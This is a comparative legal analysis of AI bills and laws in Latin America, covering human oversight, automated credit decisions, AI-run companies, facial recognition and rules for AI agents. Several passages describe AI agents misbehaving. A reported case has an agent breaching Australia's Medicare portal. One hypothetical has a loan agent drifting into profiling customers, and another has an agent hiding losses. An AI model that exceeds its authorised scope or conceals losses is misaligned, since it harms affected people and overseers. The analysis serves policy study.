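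The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process in Padilla's case. But a judge who handed the reasoning to the software would violate the right to a human judge who decides independently and gives reasons.

The Court therefore allowed judges to use AI for administrative work and for help with correcting or summarising texts, provided that they check the results, but not to interpret the facts, assess the evidence or decide the case. Judges who use AI must say so and explain how they used it, so that the parties can object, and must protect the parties' personal data. The Court ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council adopted in December 2024.

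The duty to disclose is especially useful because a litigant usually sees only the finished judgment and can't tell whether the judge or a chatbot wrote a paragraph. But the duty is easy to evade, and a judge who has relied too heavily on AI has the strongest reason to evade it.

The ruling binds judges, not banks, but its emphasis on the order of events suggests a practical test for human involvement. The bank could have clerks decide a random sample of cases before they see the agent's recommendation. If the clerks often disagreed with the agent on those cases but almost never overruled it on the others, their approval would be very weak evidence of human involvement.

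### Can Mexico's Congress pass a general AI law?

Mexico's first difficulty is whether its federal Congress has the power to legislate on AI. Article 73 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and in 2025 that list did not mention AI. Article 124 leaves unlisted subjects to the states.

Congress could still regulate much of it. Article 73 gives it power over commerce, financial services, labour and personal data held by private parties, among other subjects. Those powers would easily cover a federal law on how banks use AI to make loans, or one that sets duties for companies that sell AI systems.

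In Mexican usage, a *general law* divides responsibilities between the federation, the states and the municipalities and binds all of them. Congress normally needs express constitutional authority to pass one. Without that authority, a state government could argue that Congress has no power to tell it how to use AI in its own schools or police force.

Legislators have therefore proposed adding AI to article 73. Such an amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and a majority of the 32 state legislatures, including Mexico City's. Several proposals were before Congress in 2025, but none had received all these approvals by the end of the year.

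The high threshold for amending Mexico's constitution isn't the main obstacle. In September 2024, the governing coalition got a much more controversial amendment, on electing judges, through both chambers and most state legislatures in less than two weeks. It could presumably do the same for a short AI clause if it made this a priority.

The amendment would let Congress write a general law, but it would not settle whether that law should include risk tiers, a right to human review or a new regulator, so it would not directly help a borrower who is refused a loan.

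In April 2024, Ricardo Monreal, then a senator, proposed a federal AI bill for Mexico that followed the European approach of setting duties by level of risk. It would have given enforcement to the telecommunications regulator, the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones. Mexico has since abolished that institute and the autonomous data-protection institute, the other natural candidate. Any new general bill would have to create a regulator or rely on one that answers to the executive, and the latter would be poorly suited to supervising the government's own use of AI.

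### Mexico's narrower changes

Mexican legislators have made more progress on specific problems, especially in labour law, where Congress clearly has the power to legislate. A reform published in December 2024 covers drivers, couriers and others who work through digital platforms. It requires platforms to give workers a written policy on *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate their work.

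This rule on automated decisions is modest, but it helps people for whom Mexico's right to object works poorly. A driver who made the platform stop processing their data could no longer work there. A written policy at least lets the driver compare what the software did with what the platform said it would do. The rule also applies regardless of whether the software counts as AI or which tier it belongs in.

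Labour-law rules on AI clones of actors' and singers' voices and images have also advanced. Without such rules, employers could reuse the clones instead of hiring the performers again. The rules address performers' control over their own work rather than automated decisions, so they would not help a loan applicant assessed by software.

Narrow laws like these are easier to draft because legislators know who is affected and what went wrong. Organised groups such as actors and platform workers can also press for them. People who are refused loans are scattered, often don't know that software was involved, and have no union. If Mexico keeps legislating one problem at a time, they may be among the last to benefit.

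### Peru's statute and its regulation

Peru began with Law 31814 of July 2023, a very short law that promotes the use of AI for economic and social development. It sets out principles, including risk-based safety standards and respect for privacy, and defines a few terms. It also names the Presidency of the Council of Ministers as the authority, acting through its digital-government secretariat. It sets almost no requirements for companies.

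The government supplied the details in Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, published in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. The regulation bans some uses, treats others as high risk and classes the rest as acceptable risk. It already lists credit assessment as high risk, so a regulator would not need to add lending later.

The bank must tell people in advance, in clear terms, what its system is for and what kind of decisions it makes. It must also keep records of how the system works and ensure that a person oversees it and can intervene in its decisions. The oversight rule would achieve little if a regulator accepted the clerk's five-second approval as oversight.

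Companies in health, education, justice, security and finance have one year to comply, while those in other industries have two to four years. This order is sensible because it starts where a wrong decision can do the most harm to a person, and it gives smaller or less digital industries time to learn from banks and hospitals.

Enforcement is the weak part of Peru's framework because Law 31814 contains no fines. Under Peruvian law, only a statute can create administrative offences and penalties, unless it expressly authorises a regulation to do so. The government could therefore write duties into the decree but could not attach fines to them. The secretariat can supervise and coordinate, but penalties have to come from other bodies under other laws. For example, the data-protection authority can penalise misuse of personal data, and the consumer agency can penalise businesses that mislead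 customers.

A bank that kept poor records of its loan agent, but did not otherwise break data-protection, consumer or banking law, might face no penalty. Peru's Congress could fix this with a short amendment to Law 31814. Until then, the law leaves penalties to other statutes, as the Chilean government's new text does. Unlike the Chilean text, Peru's law keeps a list of high-risk uses, which a court or another regulator could use as evidence of what a careful bank should have done.

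Peru's sequence also has an advantage that Colombia's legislators might consider. Because the statute is so short, the executive can revise the list of high-risk uses by decree, including by shortening it, without a vote in Congress.

### The three countries compared

The Colombian column describes Bill 43 of 2025. That bill has lapsed, but Bill 25 of 2026 largely repeats it. The Mexican column describes current law because Mexico had not passed a general AI law by the end of 2025.

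| | Colombia: lapsed bill | Mexico: current law | Peru: Law 31814 and its regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Impact assessment for high-risk uses; public decisions open to review; credit not listed | Right to object under the data law; written policy on algorithms for platform workers | Advance information about the system; credit assessment is high risk |
| Human oversight | Significant intervention, with power to stop or reverse decisions, for high-risk systems | No general duty for AI systems | Required for high-risk uses, with the ability to intervene |
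| Regulator | Science ministry, with sectoral authorities | No AI regulator; a ministry supervises data protection | Digital-government secretariat |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension or closure | Only under data-protection, labour and other existing laws | None of its own; other laws may apply |

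## What do Argentina's bills propose, and what does its government want?

Argentina has no general AI law, although its legislators have filed dozens of bills. President Javier Milei's government wants to keep AI free of specific rules. But in May 2026 it sent Congress a company-law bill that would create a legal category for businesses run by AI agents. Courts in the city of Buenos Aires have stopped a facial-recognition system that led police to detain the wrong people.

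### Bills that regulate and bills that promote

*Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025) analyses 43 AI bills before Congress. Some would restrict risky systems, while others would mainly fund or encourage the use of AI.

Senator Juan Carlos Romero's risk-based bill, S-0071/2025 (*Proyecto de Ley IA*, 2025), applies to every public or private body that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. It bans "unacceptable" systems, which it defines as threats to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. It defines high-risk systems as those that cover activities open to automation and can directly affect people's rights, safety, health and the environment (the "and" is the bill's wording).

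Read literally, that "and" means a system is high risk only if it affects all four. Hardly any system does, so a court would probably treat them as alternatives, and the bank's loan agent could then be high risk. The bank would argue that nobody has a right to a loan, and the applicant would answer that people have rights to equal treatment and data protection. The applicant would have a somewhat stronger case than under the text Chile's Chamber passed, because Romero's definition is not limited to *fundamental* rights.

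The main promotional bill, the *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*, takes almost the opposite approach. Filed in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, it would set up a national scheme to promote AI in production. The scheme aims to speed up adoption in strategic industries, create national centres for applied AI, open public data for training models and encourage the state to buy AI products. None of these aims concerns people affected by automated decisions, such as those a bank's AI agent turns down.

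Bill 2130-D-2025, the Cámara de Diputados' *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* ("Regulatory and Development Framework for AI Systems", 2025), lies between the two. It covers providers, deployers and importers. Its stated objectives are to guide public bodies and to "guide and support" companies and individuals in adopting values and principles. A borrower who was refused a loan could cite such principles in a complaint, but would find it hard to win unless the bank had broken a specific duty.

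The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) deals with automated decisions more directly. The bill aims to make them transparent and to keep processes under human supervision. It would govern only how the national state designs, buys and uses AI, so a national welfare office would have to comply but a private bank would not.

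The bills also define AI differently. The Cámara de Diputados' *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* defines it as any simulation of human intelligence by machines. Unlike the Chilean definition, this one could include the bank's spreadsheet formula, because a formula that compares an income with a minimum arguably simulates the intelligence a clerk would use to do the same. The chamber's *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a bill on compensation, avoids much of this uncertainty by also covering "algorithmic decision-making systems".

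The province of Buenos Aires, which is separate from the city, has already adopted four levels of risk for AI. Its governor, Axel Kicillof, opposes Milei. The province bans social scoring, among other uses, according to El Cronista's *Kicillof regula el uso de la inteligencia artificial en la provincia*. But provinces cannot change national civil and commercial law, so such rules matter mainly for their own offices.

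### Why the same texts keep coming back

Under Law 13.640, an Argentine bill lapses unless one chamber passes it in the parliamentary year it was filed or the next one. If one chamber passes it, the other gets an additional year. The parliamentary year runs from March to February, so a bill filed in April 2024 had until the end of February 2026 to pass one chamber.

The Cámara de Diputados' *Sistema de Entornos Regulatorios Experimentales (SERE)* (2026) revives a proposal for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that Chile's 2024 bill also offered. Its first article repeats, almost word for word, that of the Cámara de Diputados' *Sistema de Entornos Regulatorios Experimentales (SERE)* (2024), which deputies filed as bill 3422-D-2024. Romero's bill likewise revives a text from 2023, S-1747/23.

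Argentina gives legislators more time to advance a bill than Colombia does, but it requires a vote of a full chamber, not just a committee. Few sponsors can expect to get that vote, because dozens of AI bills are competing and the president opposes AI legislation.

Refiling is an easy way to keep a proposal before Congress, but a 2023 text refiled unchanged in 2025 still reflects what its drafters knew about chatbots in 2023. Refiling also makes the number of bills a poor measure of progress, since one idea can appear in the records several times.

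DataGénero, a group that studies data and gender, published the guide *Regulacion de la IA en Argentina 2025* in February 2025 to make these texts easier to use and encourage a deeper, more participatory debate. The guide gives each bill a reference sheet and a comment. Its first entry is a bill that Deputy Jimena Latorre co-wrote in April 2023 to amend the law on the national science system. That bill was within weeks of its deadline when the guide appeared.

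### "Unregulated" AI

Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, set out the government's position in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026. Their plan has three pillars, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026): a commitment to keep AI unregulated, a new category of "non-human" company, and low taxes.

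Milei and Sturzenegger believe that lawmakers who regulate AI early will misunderstand it and hold back large productivity gains. They also want to attract foreign companies and investment by offering the friendliest laws and taxes available. Their model is 17th-century Amsterdam, which they credit with inventing the limited liability company and so making the Industrial Revolution possible.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because the region's older bills fit agents badly and a detailed law from 2023 might have fitted them worse. But it is a weaker argument against a general right to an explanation than against detailed rules for a particular technology.

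"Unregulated" is also an exaggeration, because the promise does not repeal Argentina's consumer law or its data-protection law, whose article 20 restricts some automated decisions by public bodies. A foreign lender that moved to Buenos Aires because of the promise would still have to answer applicants who asked for their data.

Academics and civil-society groups objected that Argentina still lacks a comprehensive framework for data protection, transparency and liability, the Buenos Aires Times reported. Their complaint is strongest on data protection, because the 2000 law still gives people who are refused loans no right to human review.

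### Companies without employees

The government's company-law bill would replace a statute in force since 1972. It has two new categories, which press reports often run together.

An *automated company* carries out its business through "autonomous algorithmic systems or artificial intelligence agents", without needing employees for its ordinary operations. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) quotes the definition and traces the proposal to academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO), which need not use AI, is a body whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a shared ledger, such as a blockchain.

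| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Any type of company in the bill; it must declare its automation in its statutes and put "Automatizada" in its name | A type of its own |
| Who directs it | The text as filed does not specify a responsible human | Human administrators, under article 260 |
| Who answers for harm | The company, with its own assets | The organisation, with its own assets, including for harm its software causes; administrators answer for their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers or breaches of the law |

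The bill defines an automated company by who does its work. Such a company could have no employees and still have a board of human directors, as many small investment companies do. The bill is more radical because it also lets companies use AI for administrative decisions without stating that a human must be responsible for them. Current law does not provide for a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

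Even a company with human directors would face new questions. Petra Cremaschi, in *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada al órgano de administración de sociedades*, asks what the directors' duty of care requires once they rely on AI. If a lender's directors approve thousands of risky loans on the advice of an agent they never tested, they look careless. It is harder to say how much testing would have been enough, and the same is true of the bank's clerk.

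### Who would answer for an automated company?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised the plan, and Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He mainly argues that a company with legal personality owns assets that people it harms can claim. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have a greater need for someone to sue. Such firms would face the same penalties as any other company, and the state could seize their assets or dissolve them.

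This is an advantage over software with no identifiable owner, but only if the company has assets. If an automated company holds US$10,000 and its agent causes US$1 million in losses, the victims can recover at most 1% from the company, and limited liability normally protects the shareholders' other property. Human-run companies can also have almost no assets, but their victims can sometimes sue a director who behaved badly. Without a human director, victims might lose that option, although whoever profits from the software could still be liable under the Civil and Commercial Code's rules on risky activities.

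Harari had also argued that an AI might act recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. Milei pointed out that Harari elsewhere compares bankruptcy to death for an AI and expects it to do anything to avoid it. Milei reasoned that an AI would then have more to lose than a human executive and would probably be more cautious. He identified an inconsistency in Harari's case, but this does not show that AI-run firms would be careful. An agent whose main goal was to avoid bankruptcy might hide losses or gamble to recover them, as some human managers do. The threat of bankruptcy would not deter an agent that did not aim to avoid it.

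Milei has a stronger argument about the Dutch East India Company, which Harari had used as a warning. The company governed territory, commanded troops and signed treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers, and the Argentine bill gives automated companies no such powers.

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's general legislation committee on 24 June and said there was no reason to expect such companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Lawyers raised similar points. In *Milei vs. Harari*, Tomeo (2026) warned against using innovation as an excuse to weaken company-law principles that have worked for decades. According to the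 legal daily Diario Judicial (2026), the hardest problem is how to attribute intent and liability in court, and prove what happened, when a business has no human operators.

Proof may be the most practical of these difficulties. A court investigating an ordinary company can question its employees, but with an automated company it would depend on the software's records and on experts who can interpret them. Under the bill, DAOs would keep digital books that let others reconstruct their finances. These would show that an agent made a payment, but not necessarily why.

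In August the governing party conceded the main point when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. The final wording was still under discussion, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also of a board with at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. That wording could weaken the concession, because a company is a legal person. If it survived, one company could supervise another, and the nearest human might be several companies away. A rival bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also allows automated companies, but it puts human responsibility in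 its title and provides for identifying a company's real owners, which would better address the shell-company problem.

The government's bill was still in committee on 2 October 2026, Abel reported.

The Argentine right to an explanation covers only decisions that are *solely* automated. A refused borrower would find it easier to invoke this right against an automated lender whose own statutes declare that it needs no staff, because that lender could hardly argue that a human took part.

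### Facial recognition in the city of Buenos Aires

The city government began using live facial recognition in April 2019 to find fugitives. Software compared faces on street and subway cameras with photographs of people on a national wanted list of roughly 40,000 names. When it found a match, it alerted the police, who stopped the person and decided what to do.

In July 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at a railway station for a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city some 600 kilometres away. He spent six days in custody before the authorities realised they wanted a different man with the same first name and surname. Someone had entered the wrong identity details in the wanted list. Errors in the database led to police checks or arrests in at least 140 other cases.

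The software had apparently recognised Ibarrola correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped. The officers did not help either, because they checked Ibarrola's identity against the same faulty record. A human check catches this kind of error only if the person checking has an independent source of information, and the bank's clerk has none.

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital-rights group, sued the city, and the human-rights organisation CELS joined the case. The evidence showed that the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data on more than seven million people, about 175 times the number on the wanted list. A judge suspended the system in April 2022.

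In September 2022 another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had used the system unconstitutionally. The city had started it without legally required safeguards, such as working oversight bodies and a prior study of its effects on people's data. An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. The courts left the city free to use facial recognition again if it first put the safeguards in place.

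The 2026 bill on AI in the public sector would not have prevented any of this, because it covers the national state and the system belonged to the city. But it would apply to the AI unit that Milei's security ministry created in July 2024. The unit's tasks include monitoring social media, using live facial recognition to find wanted people and predicting crimes from past data. Amnesty International warned that such surveillance could lead people to censor themselves.

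In his reply to Harari, Milei wrote that states worried him more than corporations because only governments have a monopoly of power. That is a good argument for strict rules on the government's own use of AI, even for someone who wants no rules for companies.

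## Do the texts cover AI agents that act over many steps?

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 and Chile's 2024 bill have no rules written for AI agents, but they cover most agents because they define AI systems broadly. It is less clear how well the bills' duties fit agents. Many of the duties suit a product that does one thing for one company, slowly enough for a person to step in, and the bank's loan agent works differently.

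### The "AI agents" in Brazil's bill are people and companies

The Brazilian bill uses the phrase *agentes de inteligência artificial* throughout, but never to mean software. Article 4 of the version that Gomes put to the Senate's AI committee defines these "agents" as the developers, distributors and deployers in an AI system's value chain and internal governance. All three are natural or legal persons, public or private. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide for industry, still uses the 2023 draft's labels, "supplier" and "operator", which also refer to people and companies.

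Article 17 requires *agentes de IA* to guarantee the security of their systems and respect the rights of people affected. This duty falls on the bank and on the firm that sold it the loan agent, but in a literal English translation it looks like a rule about how autonomous software must behave. Brazilian lawyers are unlikely to misread the term, because the LGPD already uses *agentes de tratamento* for those who process personal data.

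### What a search for software agents finds

None of the 30 definitions in article 4 describes a software agent. The closest is the definition of autonomous weapons, systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The bill bans these weapons and treats some autonomous vehicles as high risk. It describes autonomous machines only where they might physically injure someone.

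Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed an amendment on "interactive AI". Gomes's report doesn't define the term, which could mean chatbots, agents or both. Gomes called the subject important but too complex and fast-changing to settle then, and recommended further study and public hearings. But he added a clause requiring the SIA, the planned network of AI regulators, to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

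Nine months after the Senate vote, the leading digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil also left agents out of the definitions it wanted to add. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed defining vulnerable groups, data governance, data ecosystems, data life cycles and data interoperability. In July 2026 Brazil's data-protection authority, ANPD (2026), released an English version of its report on generative AI, which assesses privacy risks under the LGPD. That analysis is useful for assessing the model inside an agent, but an agent can also do harm without misusing anyone's data, for example by paying the wrong supplier.

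Chile's 2024 bill does not define agents either. Olmos and Rivera mention no separate rule for agents in the government's December 2026 replacement. They describe a freedom to develop and use AI without prior authorisation, which would presumably extend to agents.

Unlike the other texts, Argentina's company-law bill refers to "artificial intelligence agents" in the software sense, but only to define a type of company that runs on them. The bill comes from a government that has promised to leave AI unregulated, and it doesn't regulate what the agents may do.

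### Why the definitions still cover agents

Brazil's definition of an AI system, like Chile's, allows for different degrees of autonomy and for outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The bank's agent easily meets this definition because it works out its next step from an applicant's replies and can move money.

A bank transfer can count as an output under the Brazilian and Chilean definitions, even though it is also an action. Brazil's definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but introduces them with "in particular" (*em especial*), so the list is open. The transfer also follows from a decision to pay. In Chile, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia based its definition on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which adds "other output information" to a similar list. An instruction to a payment system is information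 of this kind. The ministry also explained that an AI system may stand alone or be a component of a product, so the bill would still apply if the bank built its agent into a banking app.

Neither bill increases a company's duties as its system becomes more autonomous. An AI loan agent that can send money and a system that only displays a credit score could therefore fall in the same tier. The duties also rest on five assumptions that often don't hold for agents: that a system has one intended use, makes one identifiable decision, has one deployer, works slowly enough for a human to intervene, and stays much the same after release.

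### One use and one decision

Brazil's bill classifies systems by purpose and context of use, and defines context as the specific use a system is intended for. Suppose a bank tells its agent to reduce late payments on small loans. The agent first sends reminders. It then finds that borrowers who have lost their jobs pay late, and infers from customers' account activity who might be unemployed. Later it offers these customers worse terms. The bank chose only the general goal, but the agent moved from reminders to profiling and pricing.

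Article 18 is hard to apply here, because it treats a deployer as a developer if the deployer changes a system's purpose, and no person decided to change it. The bank could argue that it never altered the purpose, and the developer could argue that it sold a reminder tool. Chile's 2024 definition of intended purpose would make the developer's argument easier, because it is based on the developer's own instructions and advertising.

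Two other Brazilian provisions are better suited to agents. The definition of general-purpose AI expressly includes systems that serve purposes they were not specifically developed or trained for, so a developer cannot treat an unplanned use as completely unexpected. Human oversight of high-risk systems must also address misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. A bank that gives an agent a broad goal and access to account records should foresee that the agent might use the records to pursue the goal.

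The word "decision" is also hard to apply to agents. A simple scoring system makes its decision at the end, but an agent makes many small choices along the way, such as which credit bureau to query, whether a payslip is legible and how long to wait for a reply. If it closes an application because the applicant took two days to send a document, the applicant may never receive a refusal to contest. Article 20 of the LGPD could still apply, because closing the application affects the applicant's interests, but the applicant would first have to find out that software closed it.

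Errors can also build up. If an agent takes 20 steps per application and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error, assuming that errors are independent. An explanation of the final score would not reveal that the agent had misread a salary in step four. For high-risk systems, article 18 requires the bank to assess accuracy and robustness from the results of using the system, which should mean testing whole applications and not just single steps.

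Companies could also try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing an agent's work among several systems. The bill exempts a system that performs only a restricted procedural task. A bank might replace its agent with five smaller ones that collect documents, check them, calculate income, rank applicants and draft letters, and then claim that each performs only a procedural task. The claim should fail for the agent that ranks applicants, because it influences the result. It is more plausible for the agent that checks documents, although its mistakes could decide who gets a loan. The definition of an AI system is broad enough for a regulator to prevent this by classifying the whole process as one system.

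The rules against discrimination cover multi-step agents best. They apply at every level of risk and protect anyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. An applicant who could show that the agent gave people from poor districts less time to reply would not need to identify a step at which it made a decision.

### One deployer

Brazil's bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit. The definition expressly includes configuring a system, maintaining it, and supplying data for its operation and monitoring, so several companies can be deployers of the same system. A credit bureau that continuously supplies data to the bank's agent, and profits from doing so, might be a deployer alongside the bank.

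The bill requires companies in the same value chain to cooperate, share the information they need and give each other technical access. Each company's duties depend on the stage it controls and what it knows about the system. For example, the bank would be responsible for the loan limits it set, and the developer for how it tested the agent.

These rules work less well when an agent chooses its own partners. Suppose the bank's agent finds an online service that verifies payslips and starts using it. The service's provider may not know that it is helping to assess loans, and nobody at the bank has checked how the service works. It is doubtful whether the two companies belong to a single value chain when nobody at either knows about the other. The simplest solution is for the bank to allow its agent to use only approved services, so that the bank knows whom to ask for information.

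### A shopper who configures an agent

A personal shopping agent makes the deployer harder to identify. Suppose a woman in Recife asks an agent to buy a washing machine for under R$2,500 and have it delivered within a week. She gives it her card details, access to her email and a list of brands to avoid. One company runs the agent and another supplies the underlying model. The agent compares shops, haggles with a seller by chat and pays.

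Under the definition, the shopper looks like a deployer. She has configured the system and uses it in her own name and for her own benefit. But article 1 excludes AI systems that a natural person uses for "exclusively private and non-economic" purposes. Buying a washing machine for one's home is private, but it is also an economic act. The 2023 draft avoided this difficulty because, as FIEMG notes, it excluded people who use a system for *non-professional* personal activities, which plainly covers the shopper.

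The shopper probably falls within the exclusion anyway. The LGPD exempts private data processing in nearly the same words, and it would be odd to treat households that keep shopping lists as data-processing businesses. If "non-economic" means not for profit, the shopper is exempt, but a shopkeeper who uses the same agent to buy stock is a deployer. The Chamber could remove the doubt by restoring "non-professional".

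Another flaw in the exclusion is that it applies to the *system*, not just the user. Read literally, it would exempt the company behind the shopping agent from the law whenever its customers were private individuals. Senators can hardly have intended this, since it would exempt many chatbots too. A more sensible reading exempts the shopper but not the company, which remains the developer and is probably also a deployer because it runs the agent for its own profit.

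Even on that reading, the company would have few duties towards her. Shopping is not on the high-risk list, so the bill would not require human oversight or operating records for her agent, although it spends her money and reads her email. If the seller in the chat is a person, they would have a right to know that the buyer's messages come from a machine. The shopper is exempt, so the company running the agent would have to tell the seller.

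### Intervening in time, and watching for changes

Brazil's oversight rule relies on a person being able to intervene in time. Whether that is possible with the bank's agent depends on the step. A clerk can correct a loan offer before the customer accepts it, but money the agent sends through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, arrives in seconds and the recipient can spend it immediately. An agent may also handle hundreds of chats at once, more than any employee could follow.

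Article 8's instruction to prioritise irreversible effects suggests that a bank should have people review the steps where mistakes are hard to undo, instead of spreading their attention evenly over 1,000 cases. For instance, the agent could collect documents without approval but hold any payment to a new account for an hour. Automatic limits like this could also serve as the alternative that a bank must adopt where human oversight is impossible or disproportionate. Chile's 2024 bill is less helpful because its oversight rule covers only how companies design their systems.

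The last assumption is that a regulator or auditor can examine a system at release and rely on the findings later. Both bills partly account for change. Brazil's definition of a system's life cycle includes retraining and later modifications, and Chile's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment. But an agent can behave differently even if nobody retrains it. It may store notes on past customers and use them in new cases, or gain access to a new database. The company that supplies the model may also replace it with a newer version.

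A Brazilian company must update its impact assessment at least when a system changes significantly. It is unclear whether 10,000 small additions to an agent's memory count as a significant change if none is significant by itself. The supplier's continuing duty to cooperate should help with the new model, because the bank can ask what has changed. The duty to keep evaluating results matters more for gradual changes. The bank could run the same 200 test applications through the agent every week and compare the answers. The equivalent duty in Chile's 2024 bill, monitoring after release, carries no fine.

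### Who would have reported the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If the same thing happened to a public health portal in Brazil or Chile with the AI bills already in force, the question would be whether those bills covered the agent's actions.

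| Text | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, AI bill | Developers, distributors and deployers must report serious security incidents | AI regulators | No fixed period; the authority would set it |
| Chile, AI bill of 2024 | Anyone may report; nobody has to | Data-protection agency, which informs the company | No deadline for the report; the company must notify affected people within 72 hours of learning of the incident |
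| Brazil, LGPD (in force) | The organisation responsible for the data | ANPD and affected people | Three working days |
| Colombia, Law 1581 (in force) | The organisation responsible for the data | Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio | 15 working days |

Brazil's bill is the only AI text in the table that would have required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI would be the developer, and also the deployer if it was using the agent itself. The breach would probably count as serious if it exposed patients' records, because Article 42 covers serious violations of fundamental rights. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have removed those words. If the agent opened the portal but read nothing, OpenAI could argue that the incident was not serious enough to report.

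The bill's separate duty to report unexpected risks immediately would probably not have helped, because it appears among the provisions on impact assessments for high-risk systems. An agent built for coding or office work would not normally be high risk, but it can still break into a health portal. This suggests that the duty should depend on what an agent has done rather than what it was built for.

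OpenAI might also rely on the exemption for research and testing before release, if it was still testing the agent. This argument looks weak because the exemption does not cover tests under real conditions, which would include tests where the agent can reach a live government portal.

Under Chile's 2024 bill, the breach would almost certainly be a serious incident, since even near misses count. But OpenAI could have stayed silent until someone else reported it. The text that Chile's Chamber passed counts only incidents that cause actual harm, so effects that a prime minister calls minor might not qualify.

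The 2024 bill covers foreign systems whose output people use in Chile, such as a scoring model that a foreign firm rents to a Chilean bank. This rule is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a Chilean portal from abroad, because the effects occur in Chile but nobody there is using the agent's output. The Brazilian bill refers to AI systems "in Brazil", but article 1 does not explain when a foreign system counts as being there.

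The data-protection laws set firm deadlines but place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. In this example that is the health service, which may not know that anything happened. OpenAI would be better placed to know, because it can examine its agent's records. A law for agents would therefore need to require the company behind the agent to inform both a regulator and the owner of the system the agent entered. With a 72-hour limit, the Australian government would have heard at least two months sooner, if OpenAI had noticed the breach at the time.

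### Should legislators write rules for agents?

The case for general wording is strong. Chile's Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia chose a broad, functional definition because AI is so adaptable and it wanted the law to keep pace with new uses. The definition has worked in one respect, because the May 2024 bill covers products that hardly any bank was using then. A legal definition of "agent" could soon be outdated and would encourage companies to relabel their products as "workflow automation". Amunátegui and colleagues, the Catholic University critics of the bill, would go further and leave most rules to specialist regulators. Under their approach, a banking regulator would set limits for loan agents, and consumer law would cover shopping agents.

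Legal scholars who study agents are less confident in existing tools. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human agents such as employees and brokers, whom the law controls through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on software that makes decisions very fast, at large scale and in ways that are hard to interpret. A bank manager can monitor a human loan officer by reviewing a few files, which give a fair idea of that person's judgment, but an AI agent may handle 999 files sensibly and fail on the next because of one oddly worded email.

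Proposals for specific rules mostly concern four things: permissions, action logs, identity and shutdown.

**Permissions** limit what an agent can reach and do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes digital credentials that let a user give an agent limited authority, building on standards that websites already use for logins. The woman in Recife could authorise one payment of up to R$2,500 without handing over her card. Neither bill requires anything similar. Brazil's rules for public bodies come closest, because they require officials to define protocols for access to high-risk systems and record who used them and why. But those protocols cover the people who use a system, and the greater danger is what the agent itself can access.

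**Action logs** record each step an agent takes, the tool it uses and the result. Both bills require some records for high-risk systems, which would help a lawyer for someone refused a loan reconstruct what happened. Extending this requirement to every agent would intrude on privacy, because a full log of a shopping agent would reveal a family's purchases and emails. Keeping logs for a short period and allowing access only after a complaint or an incident would limit the intrusion.

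**Identity** means that people and computers can tell when they are dealing with an agent, and who is behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) recommended identifiers for agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Brazil's bill would require an identifier in AI-generated text, images and audio so that others can check where the content came from. That identifier might show that a machine wrote the shopping agent's message, but not which company runs the agent or whether a real customer authorised it. An agent that breaks into a portal may not identify itself, but the portal's operator could refuse entry to any agent without an identifier.

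Shutting down an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If the bank's agent has sent the money but not the contract, switching it off leaves the borrower with a loan on unknown terms. A useful rule would require companies to plan how to finish or reverse what an agent has begun. Chile's 2024 bill would make companies switch off systems that break the rules, but it would not require such a plan.

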